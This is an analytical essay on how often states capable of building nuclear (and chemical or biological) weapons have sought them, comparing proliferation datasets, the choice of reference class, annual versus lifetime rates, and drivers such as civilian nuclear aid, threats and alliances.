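# How often technologically capable states seek nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and what this implies for AI

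## What does it mean to ask how often capable states seek weapons?

Proliferation is the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to states that did not have them. Far more states have been able to build such weapons than have built them. Since the 1980s, political scientists have tried to count the states that could build them and how many of those sought to. These counts matter to anyone who has to judge one state's intentions. A similar question now arises about states with the chips, electricity and firms to train the most advanced AI systems, but nobody has yet compiled a count for them.

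A state's technology rarely shows whether it intends to build weapons, because much of the same equipment has civilian uses. An enrichment plant makes fuel for power stations and can also make the core of a bomb. A pesticide factory uses much of the chemistry of a nerve-agent plant, and a vaccine maker grows microbes in the kind of tank that a weapons programme would use. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, recounts that as early as 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American study of how to control atomic energy internationally, concluded that atomic weapons and civilian nuclear power rest on the same industry. Miller also describes how a power programme can give a weapons effort political cover. The Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons, guarantees its members peaceful nuclear technology,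 which can include enrichment. A government that wants a bomb can therefore buy the same equipment as one that wants only electricity, and give the same explanation for it.

An observer who knows only that a state has an enrichment plant has to ask how often states with such plants turn out to want a weapon. This frequency is a base rate, meaning the share of a group that has a given property, before considering evidence about any particular member. The group is called the reference class, for instance all states that have run an enrichment plant. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, requires a base rate as its starting point. But every state belongs to many reference classes, such as plant owners, treaty members and countries with a hostile neighbour. Each class has its own rate, and there is no formula for choosing the right one.

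Even within one class of weapon, the rate depends on who counts as capable, what counts as seeking, and which period is covered. Two scholars who agree on all the historical facts can therefore publish rates that differ by a factor of two.

### Who counts as capable

A state has latent capability, or latency, when it has the technical means to build a weapon but has not built one. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, treats latency as the time a government would need to produce a nuclear weapon, starting from what it has today. He distinguishes this from self-sufficiency, which is how far a state could get without foreign help. A country with steelworks, chemists and a good electricity grid may score well on self-sufficiency but still be many years from a bomb.

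The main obstacle that keeps a state years away from a bomb is usually getting fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. It does not occur naturally in usable form. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions and is only about 1 per cent heavier. Enrichment uses this small difference in weight to raise the share of uranium-235, now mostly by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a weapon typically uses about 90 per cent, and the same centrifuges can produce both. The other route is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A state then has to extract it chemically from intensely radioactive spent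 fuel, a process called reprocessing. Specialists abbreviate enrichment and reprocessing as ENR.

Analysts generally regard getting fissile material as the hardest step towards a bomb, as Hymans notes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a 2012 book on why weapons projects succeed or fail. Sagan cites figures from a 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Of 18 countries that took an interest in centrifuge enrichment, seven produced more than a few grams, and reaching significant production took 14 years on average. For reprocessing, 13 of 19 succeeded, taking ten years on average. Sagan doubts that these averages predict much, because they mix rich industrial states with poor ones and because export controls have tightened since the early cases. Still, the figures show why a working plant is a good marker of capability, since its owner has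 got past a stage at which many other countries failed.

A state with fissile material must still turn it into metal, design a weapon, build it and perhaps test it. In 1977 a team under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated that a state could do all this within a year if it already had fissile material, but would need four years if it had only a reactor and at least six if it started from nothing. Sagan objects that these estimates assume every state would work with American competence and wartime urgency. They also don't specify what kind of weapon the state wants. Outside observers often say that Japan could build a bomb in six months to a year, but an internal Japanese government study reportedly arrived at three to five years because it assumed a warhead small enough to fit on a missile.

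Chemical and biological weapons have no counterpart to fissile material. Chlorine, which the German army used as a weapon at Ypres in 1915, is an ordinary industrial chemical that also disinfects drinking water. The chemist who discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936 was looking for an insecticide. Microbes multiply, so a state doesn't need to stockpile a rare ingredient, and pharmaceutical plants and breweries already have equipment for growing them. Turning any of this into a weapon that works on a battlefield takes further skill, but it doesn't require a large, unmistakable facility like an enrichment plant. Almost any state with a modern chemical or drug industry is therefore "capable" in some sense. Anyone computing how often capable states seek these weapons has to decide which states to count, and there is no obvious cutoff.

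Even with the nuclear marker available, estimates of how many states could build a bomb have ranged from about 30 to 69. The political scientist Stephen Meyer, in a 1984 book that Sagan examines closely, scored countries on ten technical and economic indicators, using proxies for those he could not observe directly. He assumed that a state had nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and that it had experts in electronics and explosives if it manufactured cars, or assembled them and also made radios and televisions. Meyer found 34 capable states in 1982. Richard Stoll later extended the series and found 48 in 1992, but he had dropped Meyer's requirement that a state have uranium deposits on its own territory, because he assumed that any state could buy uranium on the world market. In an earlier book, Hymans used Stoll's data to argue that far more states could build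 nuclear weapons than have done so.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, cited a figure in 2004 of 40 or more countries with the "know-how" to make nuclear weapons, but added that they would also need the fissile material. Sagan traces how others dropped this condition as they repeated the number, until Greenpeace wrote in 2005 that ElBaradei had admitted that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. The physicist Frank Barnaby used the loosest test, implying that any state with a civil nuclear programme qualifies, which could mean as many as 69 states. The strictest test counts only states that have built an enrichment or reprocessing plant, which gives about 30.

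These tests measure different things, and some of them measure latency badly. Sagan points out that Stoll's indicators put North Korea among the states that could not build a bomb in 1992, although the IAEA discovered that the country had removed fuel rods containing plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor in 1989, 1990 and 1991. A similar, later index ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea for 2001, five years before the first North Korean nuclear test. Counting 69 capable states instead of 30 cuts the base rate by more than half for the same number of weapons programmes. But the stricter test biases the rate upward. Some governments built their enrichment plant because they had already decided on a bomb, so a count of plant owners reflects intent as well as ability.

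### What counts as seeking

Scholars mostly divide a state's path to a weapon into three stages. Exploration is studying whether to start a weapons programme. Pursuit is running a programme to produce a weapon. Acquisition, or possession, is having a usable one. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built their dataset around three stages, and Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, likewise separates countries that explored a programme, countries that launched one, and countries that acquired weapons they could deliver.

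The British and American wartime programmes show how a state moves from exploring a weapon to developing it. Britain began exploring in April 1940, when the government set up a committee to carry out a pilot study of an atomic bomb. In September 1941 Winston Churchill and the military chiefs gave the weapon priority, and a dedicated project began the following month. In the United States, President Roosevelt created a Uranium Committee after receiving a letter from Albert Einstein, but he did not approve a plan to develop the weapon until January 1942. These dates come from Jo and Gartzke (2006), *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, the manual for another widely used dataset. Jo and Gartzke date a programme from the year in which the state's highest decision maker authorises it.

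That rule works well for governments that have since opened their archives. For states that never declared a programme, Jo and Gartzke instead use the year in which nuclear activity visibly increased as the start date. They date Iran's first programme to 1974, when the Shah's government founded an atomic energy organisation and signed a ten-year fuel contract with the United States. A country that wanted only electricity might have done both. In such cases, coders have inferred intent from equipment, so the data contain the same ambiguity that a base rate is supposed to help resolve.

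Coders also disagree about how much a state must do to count as pursuing weapons. In *Making it Personal*, a study of dictators and the bomb, Way and Weeks (2012) note that Jo and Gartzke code Sweden as having had a full weapons programme, while Singh and Way code it as having had something less. Way and Weeks argue that reasonable analysts can set the threshold at different levels, so they run their analysis on both datasets. Hymans reserves "pursuit" for states that decided on a dedicated effort, and classes states that were hedging, or deliberately keeping the option of a weapon open, as explorers.

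Researchers can disagree about when a state acquired nuclear weapons, even when it has conducted a nuclear test, which is hard to miss. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Hymans counts its project as ending in success that year. Jo and Gartzke date India's acquisition to 1988, when it had weapon components ready for quick assembly. They apply the same test of readiness to Israel, which they count as a nuclear state from 1966 without an explosion to go by. Hymans (2010) describes American intelligence agencies changing their criterion while assessing North Korea. In the 1980s they asked whether the country would develop and test a weapon. By the early 1990s they had lost confidence in testing as an indicator, and were asserting that North Korea had weapons because it had allegedly accumulated enough fissile material for one and meant to use it for that purpose.

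The rate of exploration is at least as high as the rate of pursuit, provided that every state with a programme also counts as having explored one, and the rate of pursuit is at least as high as the rate of acquisition. A figure for states that "sought the bomb" is therefore hard to interpret unless the writer says which step it counts.

### Over what period

Suppose that 20 states are capable of building some weapon, and that 5 of them start a programme over 50 years. The lifetime share is 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent. The annual rate is the chance that a state with no programme starts one in a given year. Twenty states over 50 years make 1,000 state-years, so 5 starts give an annual rate of 0.5 per cent.

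The exact figure is a little higher, because a state can start its first programme only once, so the years after it does so should not be counted. If the five states started halfway through the period on average, they contribute an average of 25 years each instead of 50. That leaves 875 state-years and a rate of about 0.57 per cent a year. A state with a 0.57 per cent chance of starting each year has a 99.43 per cent chance of not starting in that year, and about a 75 per cent chance of not starting in 50 years. Its chance of starting at some point in the 50 years is therefore about 25 per cent, which matches the original figure.

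Both numbers are correct, but they cover different periods. The probability that a state will start a programme within the next five years is a little under 3 per cent, so quoting 25 per cent would exaggerate the danger about ninefold. It would also be a mistake to dismiss half a per cent a year as negligible, because over two generations it amounts to one state in four.

Counting state-years also accounts for how long each state has been capable. A state that finished its enrichment plant ten years ago has had far less time to start a programme than one that finished it fifty years ago, but the lifetime share counts them equally. An annual rate weights each state by the years in which it could have acted. This is one reason researchers such as Singh and Way use hazard models, statistical methods that estimate the chance of an event per unit of time among those to whom it has not yet happened.

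An annual rate is an average, so it can mislead if behaviour changed over the period. If all five states had started in the first decade, the rate would have been nearly 3 per cent a year for that decade and zero for the next forty years. Whether 0.57 per cent was a useful estimate for next year would then depend on whether the conditions of the first decade could return.

The share of capable states that have a programme running at a given moment is a separate quantity, and often the one an intelligence analyst needs. It depends on how long programmes last as well as how often they start. If each of the five programmes ran for ten years within the period, they fill 50 of the 1,000 state-years, so on average one state in 20, or 5 per cent, has a programme under way at any given time. An analyst who suspects a secret programme today should start from that 5 per cent, because the 25 per cent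 counts every state that had a programme at any point in the period, including those whose programmes ended decades ago.

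## How many states able to build nuclear weapons have tried to?

Roughly 25 to 30 per cent of the states that have run a research reactor have at some time had a nuclear weapons programme. Among states that have had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, the share is about 60 per cent. No single dataset gives either figure. Calculating them requires matching, country by country, some scholars' lists of states that tried to build nuclear weapons with other scholars' lists of states that were able to.

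### The states that tried

Singh and Way built a dataset to study what drives states to seek nuclear weapons. *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity for Nuclear Proliferation* (Coles, Dalton and colleagues, 2011), a study for the US Department of Energy, describes the dataset. It covers 154 countries from 1945 to 2000, with one entry per country per year. Each entry classes the country as not interested in nuclear weapons, exploring them, pursuing them or acquiring them, and includes measures of its wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and political system.

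A government counts as exploring nuclear weapons only if it has authorised a look at the option or tied its nuclear research to the defence agencies that would oversee a weapons effort. It counts as pursuing them only if it has made an explicit effort to get them. Singh and Way classify Switzerland, which seriously considered a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, as only exploring.

Some of these dates have since changed as new evidence came out, and Way and Weeks print a revised version that runs to 2009. It names 25 countries, 19 of which pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, counting the United States, which already had the bomb in the year the data begin. Ten of the 19 acquired them. The other six countries, Algeria, Indonesia, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, only explored the option.

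Jo and Gartzke recognise only two stages, a programme and possession, and they list 21 states with programmes. They have no category for exploration, so they must decide whether each borderline country had a programme. They count Sweden, Yugoslavia and Romania. They exclude Egypt because it never obtained the large reactors it would have needed to make plutonium, and Australia because the work it joined in the 1950s was a British-led project. Their list also covers years before 1945, so it includes wartime Germany and Japan, which fall outside Singh and Way's period.

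Sixteen states appear on both lists of programmes and 24 on at least one. (Anyone repeating the comparison should use Jo and Gartzke's own codebook. The copy of their dates in Way and Weeks leaves Argentina blank, while the codebook gives it a programme from 1976 to 1990.)

Bleek tried to reduce this kind of disagreement. He gives a reason and documentation for each date, notes plausible alternatives, and says where he differs from earlier scholars. He finds that 31 countries at least explored a programme and that ten acquired weapons they could deliver.

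Bleek's publishers give two figures for the number of states that launched programmes. The summary on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center gives 17. A copy that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies posted eleven days after the original gives 16. So does a news story by Gudbergsdottir, which refers to the paper's introduction and was written for the institute where Bleek teaches. The copy credits the Harvard page as its source, so Harvard probably published 16 first and corrected it later. The difference matters little here, because it changes the rate among reactor states by not much more than one percentage point.

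Where Bleek draws the line between exploring and pursuing matters more. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) extends his codings to 2023 and defines the categories. A country is "considering" nuclear weapons if its leaders are weighing whether to seek them, or if it is building up its ability to make them without a dedicated programme. Pursuit requires an active programme, aimed either at weapons or at the ability to produce them at short notice. A government can therefore do a good deal of weapons-related work without being classed as pursuing weapons.

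### The states that could

None of these lists gives a good count of the countries able to build nuclear weapons. Jo and Gartzke scored the capability of 192 countries from 0 to 7, with one point each for such things as uranium deposits, steel or aluminium production, and three years of running a reactor. Coles and colleagues note that the scoring assumes countries never lose a capability. Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the top score in 2001, though none of them had a nuclear power station or a way to make fissile material.

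Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, pointed out those four cases and instead looked directly for enrichment and reprocessing plants. They started with the 69 countries that had operated at least one research reactor, reasoning that a state without one was unlikely to manage enrichment or reprocessing. This threshold is low enough to include Jamaica. For each country they searched trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources. They counted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and ruled a country out only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such a plant.

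That procedure ruled out 38 of the 69 countries. The other 31 started at least one ENR plant between 1939 and 2012, and ten of them acquired nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach found 241 plants. A later release, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016), lists 253 for the same years.

The 31 states are a mixed group. Seven of them, including Iran and India, built ten or more plants each, and six built only one. About 40 per cent of the plants are laboratory facilities, which are usually meant to show that a technique works. Yugoslavia is on the list although its plants could produce only small amounts of plutonium. A plant counts once construction starts, even if it never runs, though most were finished.

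Fuhrmann and Tkach accept that some readers will find this too generous, and they designed the data so that anyone can drop the laboratory-only states. But a high threshold on plant size would exclude Israel and North Korea, which both made enough material for bombs without a commercial-scale plant. The Netherlands, by contrast, has commercial plants but has shown no serious interest in a weapon.

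For each plant, Fuhrmann and Tkach also recorded whether it served a military purpose and whether construction began in secret. Twenty-two of the 31 states had at least one military plant, and 21 had at least one that they began building in secret.

The 69 states with reactors are worth keeping as the broadest class of capable states, because SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, holds that every state operating a nuclear reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to produce fissile material for weapons. But most of the 69 lack a plant to extract the plutonium that their reactors make.

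### Matching the lists

Two of the counts above are 31, but they cover different sets of countries. Bleek's 31 explored a weapons programme, while Fuhrmann and Tkach's 31 built plants. For example, the Netherlands built plants without seeking a bomb, and Switzerland explored a bomb without building a plant. Treating the two sets as the same would wrongly suggest that every capable state has considered building nuclear weapons.

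When the lists are matched by name, all 24 states with a programme on either Singh and Way's list or Jo and Gartzke's are among the 31 ENR states, a stronger pattern than the totals suggest. None of the 38 reactor states without an ENR plant has a programme on either list. Syria would probably be an exception if the coders had included it, since Israel bombed a site there in 2007 that could have served a weapons effort.

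Seven ENR states are on neither list of programmes: Algeria, Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway. A looser definition of "programme" would leave fewer. Singh and Way date Algeria's exploration of nuclear weapons from 1983. A looser list by the analyst Ariel Levite, which Jo and Gartzke summarise, puts Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway among states that "tried but gave up". If these five are counted, only Belgium and Czechoslovakia built ENR plants with no interest in a weapon.

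The table shows the share of each class that ever reached each stage. For Bleek's figures, all his countries are assumed to be among the 69, and his explorers have not been matched against the ENR states.

| What the state did | Whose count | States | Share of the 69 reactor states | Share of the 31 ENR states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explored a programme or went further | Bleek | 31 | 45% | not matched |
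| Explored a programme or went further | Singh and Way, revised | 25 | 36% | 74% (23 states) |
| Had a military ENR plant | Fuhrmann and Tkach | 22 | 32% | 71% |
| Had a weapons programme | Jo and Gartzke | 21 | 30% | 68% |
| Had a weapons programme | Singh and Way, revised | 19 | 28% | 61% |
| Launched a weapons programme | Bleek | 17 | 25% | at most 55% |
| Acquired nuclear weapons | Fuhrmann and Tkach | 10 | 14% | 32% |

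The share of capable states that have sought nuclear weapons depends much more on which states count as capable than on which scholar's list of programmes is used. Jo and Gartzke's 21 programmes amount to 11 per cent of the 192 countries in their capability data, 30 per cent of the reactor states and 68 per cent of the ENR states. Among reactor states, switching from one scholar's list to another's changes the rate by about six percentage points at most. Miller compared states with and without civilian nuclear energy programmes and found that those with them were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons.

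About half of the states that started a programme ended up with a weapon. The figure is ten of 17 in Bleek's count, and ten of 21 in Jo and Gartzke's list if North Korea's later success is included.

More states had a military plant (22) than had a weapons programme by Bleek's count (17) because Fuhrmann and Tkach define a military plant broadly. They call a plant military if a source ties it to a weapons programme, if it made or was meant to make bomb material, or if the armed forces helped to build or run it. A state whose army runs a laboratory that separates a little plutonium therefore counts as having a military plant, even if no government ever decided to build a bomb. Bleek would count that state only as having explored nuclear weapons.

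Fuhrmann and Tkach write that 71 per cent of ENR states built their plants at least partly to be able to make bombs, which is a stronger claim about the 22 than the coding rule supports. It may well be true of most of the 22, but military involvement alone does not prove it.

### Plants built for bombs

Weapons programmes are uncommon among states with reactors and common among states with ENR plants. In many cases, though, the state wanted a bomb first and built the plant as a result, so the data don't show that owning an enrichment plant gives a state a 60 or 70 per cent chance of seeking nuclear weapons.

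According to Jo and Gartzke's codebook, President Park of South Korea ordered a committee to explore ways of producing nuclear weapons in 1971, a year before the country's agreement with France for a reprocessing plant. Taiwan's defence ministry proposed a weapons programme in 1967, two years before the country began building its nuclear infrastructure. Argentina's programme dates from 1976, two years before its military government decided to build a reprocessing plant and secretly began an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu.

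These countries are in the ENR class because they wanted a weapon, or at least the option of one, so it is partly circular to count them and then report that most ENR states sought weapons. About 60 per cent of the plants in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data had military uses, although the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) account for nearly 40 per cent of those military plants.

If a government announces an enrichment plant, invites inspectors and says it wants reactor fuel, an analyst who starts from 68 per cent is treating it as a typical member of a class that includes Pakistan, Iraq and the wartime United States. A better starting point would be the rate among states whose plants began as civilian projects, but that rate is hard to estimate. Excluding every state with a military plant would not give it, because Fuhrmann and Tkach label a plant military partly on the evidence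 of a weapons programme. The nine remaining states would therefore have a rate near zero by definition.

Sorting the states by secrecy is fairer, because it doesn't require judging why they built their plants. Ten of the 31 states never began a plant in secret. Fuhrmann and Tkach say that the other 21 all arguably had dedicated weapons programmes, though they concede that scholars still dispute how much some of these states wanted the bomb. If they are right, even the broadest count, which lists 24 states with weapons programmes, includes only three of the ten open builders. Two of those three are probably Germany and Japan, whose wartime programmes ended long before they built these plants. Leaving those two out gives a rough rate for open builders that is closer to one in ten than to two in three, but ten states are too few for a more precise estimate.

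The filter also works better in hindsight than for an analyst today. Historians know which plants began in secret because somebody found them. A state with a declared plant under inspection may also have a secret one, and it will look like an open builder until somebody finds the secret plant. So the low rate is the right starting point only to the extent that the analyst trusts the inspectors to have found every plant.

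Some states may also want a plant for the influence it brings, without meaning to go further. In a preliminary analysis of conflicts between 1945 and 2000, Fuhrmann and Tkach estimate that having an ENR plant but no bomb is correlated with a nearly 40 per cent lower chance of being the target of a military dispute. In 2025 Fuhrmann argued that countries can get some of the benefits of nuclear deterrence without building a weapon, a claim he returned to in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026). If governments believe this, more of them will build plants as a hedge, and the share of ENR states with a weapons programme should fall.

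### From 2012 to the end of 2026

That share had been falling for decades before Fuhrmann and Tkach's data end. According to the revised Singh and Way dates, seven countries were pursuing nuclear weapons in 1987: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. That year 22 countries had operating ENR plants, about the same number as since the early 1970s. Eight of the 22 were presumably the states that already had weapons. If all seven pursuers had a plant running, half of the other 14 ENR states were pursuing weapons. By 2000 only three countries were still pursuing them, and by 2009 only Iran was.

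New programmes stopped even earlier, with none recorded after 1985 by either Singh and Way or Jo and Gartzke. Way and Weeks count 17 starts between 1946 and 2009 in the Singh and Way data. Over roughly 7,900 country-years, that means about 0.2 per cent of all countries, capable or not, started a programme in an average year. That average is too high for the decades since 1985.

No government is publicly known to have begun its first nuclear weapons programme since 2012, but secret programmes take time to surface, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Fuhrmann and Tkach likewise say that any plants missing from their list are most likely recent ones in countries already under suspicion. Any such count is therefore less reliable for the last ten or fifteen years than for earlier decades.

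The group of states with enrichment plants has not changed much either. RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, lists five countries that enrich uranium but have no nuclear weapons and, according to the commentary, no intention of building them: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. All five were already among the 31. The IAEA's *Annual Report for 2019* (2020) lists three enrichment plants under inspection in Argentina and five in Brazil.

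Of those five countries, only the Netherlands appears on neither list of past weapons programmes. Argentina and Brazil both had programmes until 1990, and Germany and Japan had theirs during the Second World War. The group's lifetime rate is therefore 80 per cent, but none of the five has a known programme today. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann uses Brazil, Germany and Japan as his examples of countries that can build the bomb and choose not to. That is a fair description of the present, and it shows that a lifetime rate may be a poor guide to what a state wants now.

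More states may soon join them. RSIS reports that a growing number of countries are asking for access to enrichment, partly because Russia has over 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity and partly because of small modular reactors, a new type of compact power plant. Many of these reactors will need uranium enriched to 5 to 20 per cent, a higher level than ordinary power stations use. A state with stocks of this uranium could produce weapons-grade material sooner.

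South Korea already has the technology. According to *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, a survey by the PIR Center, a Russian institute, it has 26 power reactors and has developed its own enrichment and reprocessing methods. A large new plant there would expand the capacity of a state already among the 31. Both lists include a South Korean weapons programme in the 1970s.

Iran is the hardest case to bring up to date. Singh and Way date its programme from the mid-1980s and give no end date, as do Jo and Gartzke. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. In January 2026 RSIS still estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in less than a year, because it had already enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The 2015 nuclear agreement had aimed to keep that time at a full year.

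By enriching uranium to 60 per cent, Iran had done most of the work of reaching weapons grade. Its leaders may still not have decided to build a weapon, since the stock could equally serve as a hedge or a bargaining chip. Jo and Gartzke could code Iran as having a programme without proof of such a decision, because their test for an undeclared programme is a noticeable increase in nuclear activity. Bombing can destroy plants without settling what the leaders intended. If Iran is added to the five countries that RSIS names, the group's current rate of pursuit is one in six if Iran is coded as pursuing a weapon and zero if it is not.

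## What makes a capable state more or less likely to try?

Pakistan and the Netherlands have both run enrichment plants, but Pakistan had just lost a war to India when it began its weapons programme in 1972, while the Netherlands had NATO's protection. A single rate for all states with enrichment plants doesn't account for such differences. Political scientists have tried for more than two decades to measure how much they matter. Researchers mostly agree that external threats and industrial strength make a programme more likely, but disagree about the effect of civilian nuclear technology.

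Most of these studies start from year-by-year data on each country, like Singh and Way's. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance that a country starts a weapons programme in a given year, each x is one of its traits, and each b is a weight chosen to best fit the historical record. The odds are p / (1 − p). If a trait is one that a country either has or lacks, having it multiplies the odds by e^b, which is called the odds ratio. Starts are so rare that the odds and the probability are almost equal, so an odds ratio of 3 raises an annual chance of 0.2 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

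The regression estimates each weight while holding the other traits fixed. Industrial countries build more power stations and would also find it easier to build a bomb, so in a simple comparison, an effect of industry might look like an effect of power stations. Including industry in the model helps separate the two, but the very small number of starts in the data limits how well this works.

### Civilian nuclear technology

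*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examthe effects of more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, to supply another state with nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. One explanation is that civilian help makes a later bomb programme cheaper.

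Other kinds of nuclear help show a similar pattern. Earlier work by Kroenig linked proliferation to transfers of sensitive technology, including enrichment and reprocessing equipment (described in Gartzke and Kroenig 2014). Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own technical assistance projects since 1972 and found that states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. This is awkward for the IAEA, because states get its help in return for promising not to seek nuclear weapons.

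The help may not have caused the programmes. As with enrichment plants, leaders may already have wanted a bomb when they asked for help, and researchers can't observe their private motives.

Miller studied only nuclear power stations. His article gives the annual rates at which states started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000, under two definitions of an energy programme. The numbers of starts in the table below are calculated from his rates.

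| What counts as an energy programme | Annual rate without one | Annual rate with one | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.25% (14 starts in 5,606 country-years) | 0.17% (1 start in 592) | 0.70 |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% (11 starts in 5,418) | 0.51% (4 starts in 780) | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if energy programmes made no difference. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

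Miller's critics point to the second row, where the rate with an energy programme is two and a half times the rate without one. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, accuses Miller of favouring the findings he likes. It also calls the gap statistically significant. The gap isn't significant by the usual standard, though Miller describes it as close. The group's objection to the definition is reasonable, because a state building its first reactor already has foreign contracts, nuclear engineers in training and a peaceful explanation for both, so there is no obvious reason to exclude it.

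But the second row is based on four starts. If one of them moved to the other column, the rate with an energy programme would fall from 0.51 to 0.38 per cent. Iran could reasonably be moved, because it had suspended work on its Bushehr reactor when its weapons programme began, during the war with Iraq. Miller finds that without Iran the p-value rises to 0.26.

Miller mainly argues that countries with nuclear energy programmes differ from other countries in ways that affect their odds of starting a weapons programme. After he controls for industrial capacity and income, the odds ratio for having a reactor built or under construction is 1.4, which he can't distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity has an odds ratio of 7.24 in the same model. He ran nine models, combining three measures of energy programmes with three sets of controls. An energy programme slightly lowered the odds of starting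 a weapons programme in seven of them, but the effect wasn't significant in any of the nine. Miller acknowledges that with so few starts, these tests could easily miss a moderate effect.

WISE also disputes how Miller classifies countries. He counts 17 states that pursued weapons after 1954, ten of which had an energy programme at the time. WISE would add Australia and Iraq to those ten. John Gorton, the Australian prime minister who pushed for a power reactor around 1970, later said that it had appealed partly because it could make a bomb. An Iraqi weapons scientist described buying a research reactor on the pretext of preparing for nuclear power. These cases show that governments can use plans for power stations as cover. Miller's measure excludes such plans because it begins with construction.

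However, 12 out of 17 is the share of weapons-seekers that had energy programmes. The base rate needed is the share of all states with energy programmes that sought weapons, which must also count the 28 countries that Miller lists as having energy programmes by 2009 and never pursuing a bomb. In five of his ten cases, the weapons programme came first. Argentina was the only country where a power reactor was running before the weapons programme began.

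Whether to use the raw rate or the adjusted odds ratio depends on the question. The adjusted odds ratio is the better guide for a government deciding whether to sell a reactor, because the government wants to know if the reactor itself would make the buyer more likely to seek a bomb. An analyst who knows only that a state has a reactor, or is building one, should start from the raw rate of about 0.5 per cent a year, because the state probably has the industry that usually goes with a reactor. Once the analyst also knows how industrial the state is, knowing about the reactor changes the estimate little.

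Miller attributes the weak correlation between nuclear power and nuclear weapons to monitoring and the threat of sanctions. An energy programme gives foreign intelligence agencies obvious places to watch and suppliers to question. In 60 declassified American assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15 per cent of the time if the country had an energy programme and 52 per cent if it did not. The United States had sanctions in force in 29 per cent of the years in which states with energy programmes were pursuing weapons, compared with 9 per cent for pursuers without them.

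A nuclear energy programme also gives a state more to lose by seeking weapons. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear work, most said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden originally planned to get plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its power reactors. It later depended on American heavy water and enriched uranium, which it could not use for a bomb without putting its electricity plans at risk.

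This restraint works only if suppliers are willing to enforce it. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while running energy programmes. The United States never sanctioned France, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it put other interests first. Its leverage as a supplier has also shrunk. In 2017, about 60 power reactors were under construction worldwide, and American firms had won only four export sales among them.

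Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power and never began building a power reactor. Such a country may gain trained staff and perhaps a research reactor without coming to depend on foreign fuel for its electricity. Miller similarly argues that losing a power industry hurts far more than losing a cooperation agreement.

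Energy programmes may also increase the number of capable states without raising the share that try to get weapons. Of the 21 countries that built enrichment or reprocessing plants but never acquired weapons, 15 had energy programmes. A state that builds an enrichment plant because of its power programme joins the group with the highest lifetime rate of trying, even if it never wanted a weapon.

### Threats, allies and leaders

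Singh and Way estimated how a country's security affects its chance of acquiring a bomb, and Coles and colleagues tabulate the results. In their hazard model, a long-running rivalry with another state made acquisition about eight times as likely in a given year. More frequent military disputes raised the chance by 52 per cent, and an alliance with a great power lowered it by 64 per cent. None of the three effects was statistically significant in that model, but all three were in a logistic regression on the same data. Jo and Gartzke also found that security concerns and technical capability help explain which states start programmes.

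A state has less reason to build nuclear weapons if an ally that has them can protect it. But South Korea was allied with the United States when President Park began exploring a bomb. Park had come to power in a coup, and wrote that his country must not rely too heavily on the United States. Another leader might have been willing to rely on the alliance.

In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) tested whether former rebels like Park behave differently from other leaders. They compared 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000 by whether each had earlier taken part in an effort to overthrow a government. They defined rebels broadly, including Mao Zedong, who fought a civil war, the nonviolent Jawaharlal Nehru, and Charles de Gaulle, who kept fighting Germany after France surrendered. They expected former rebels to value national independence highly, distrust allies'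 promises and accept more risk.

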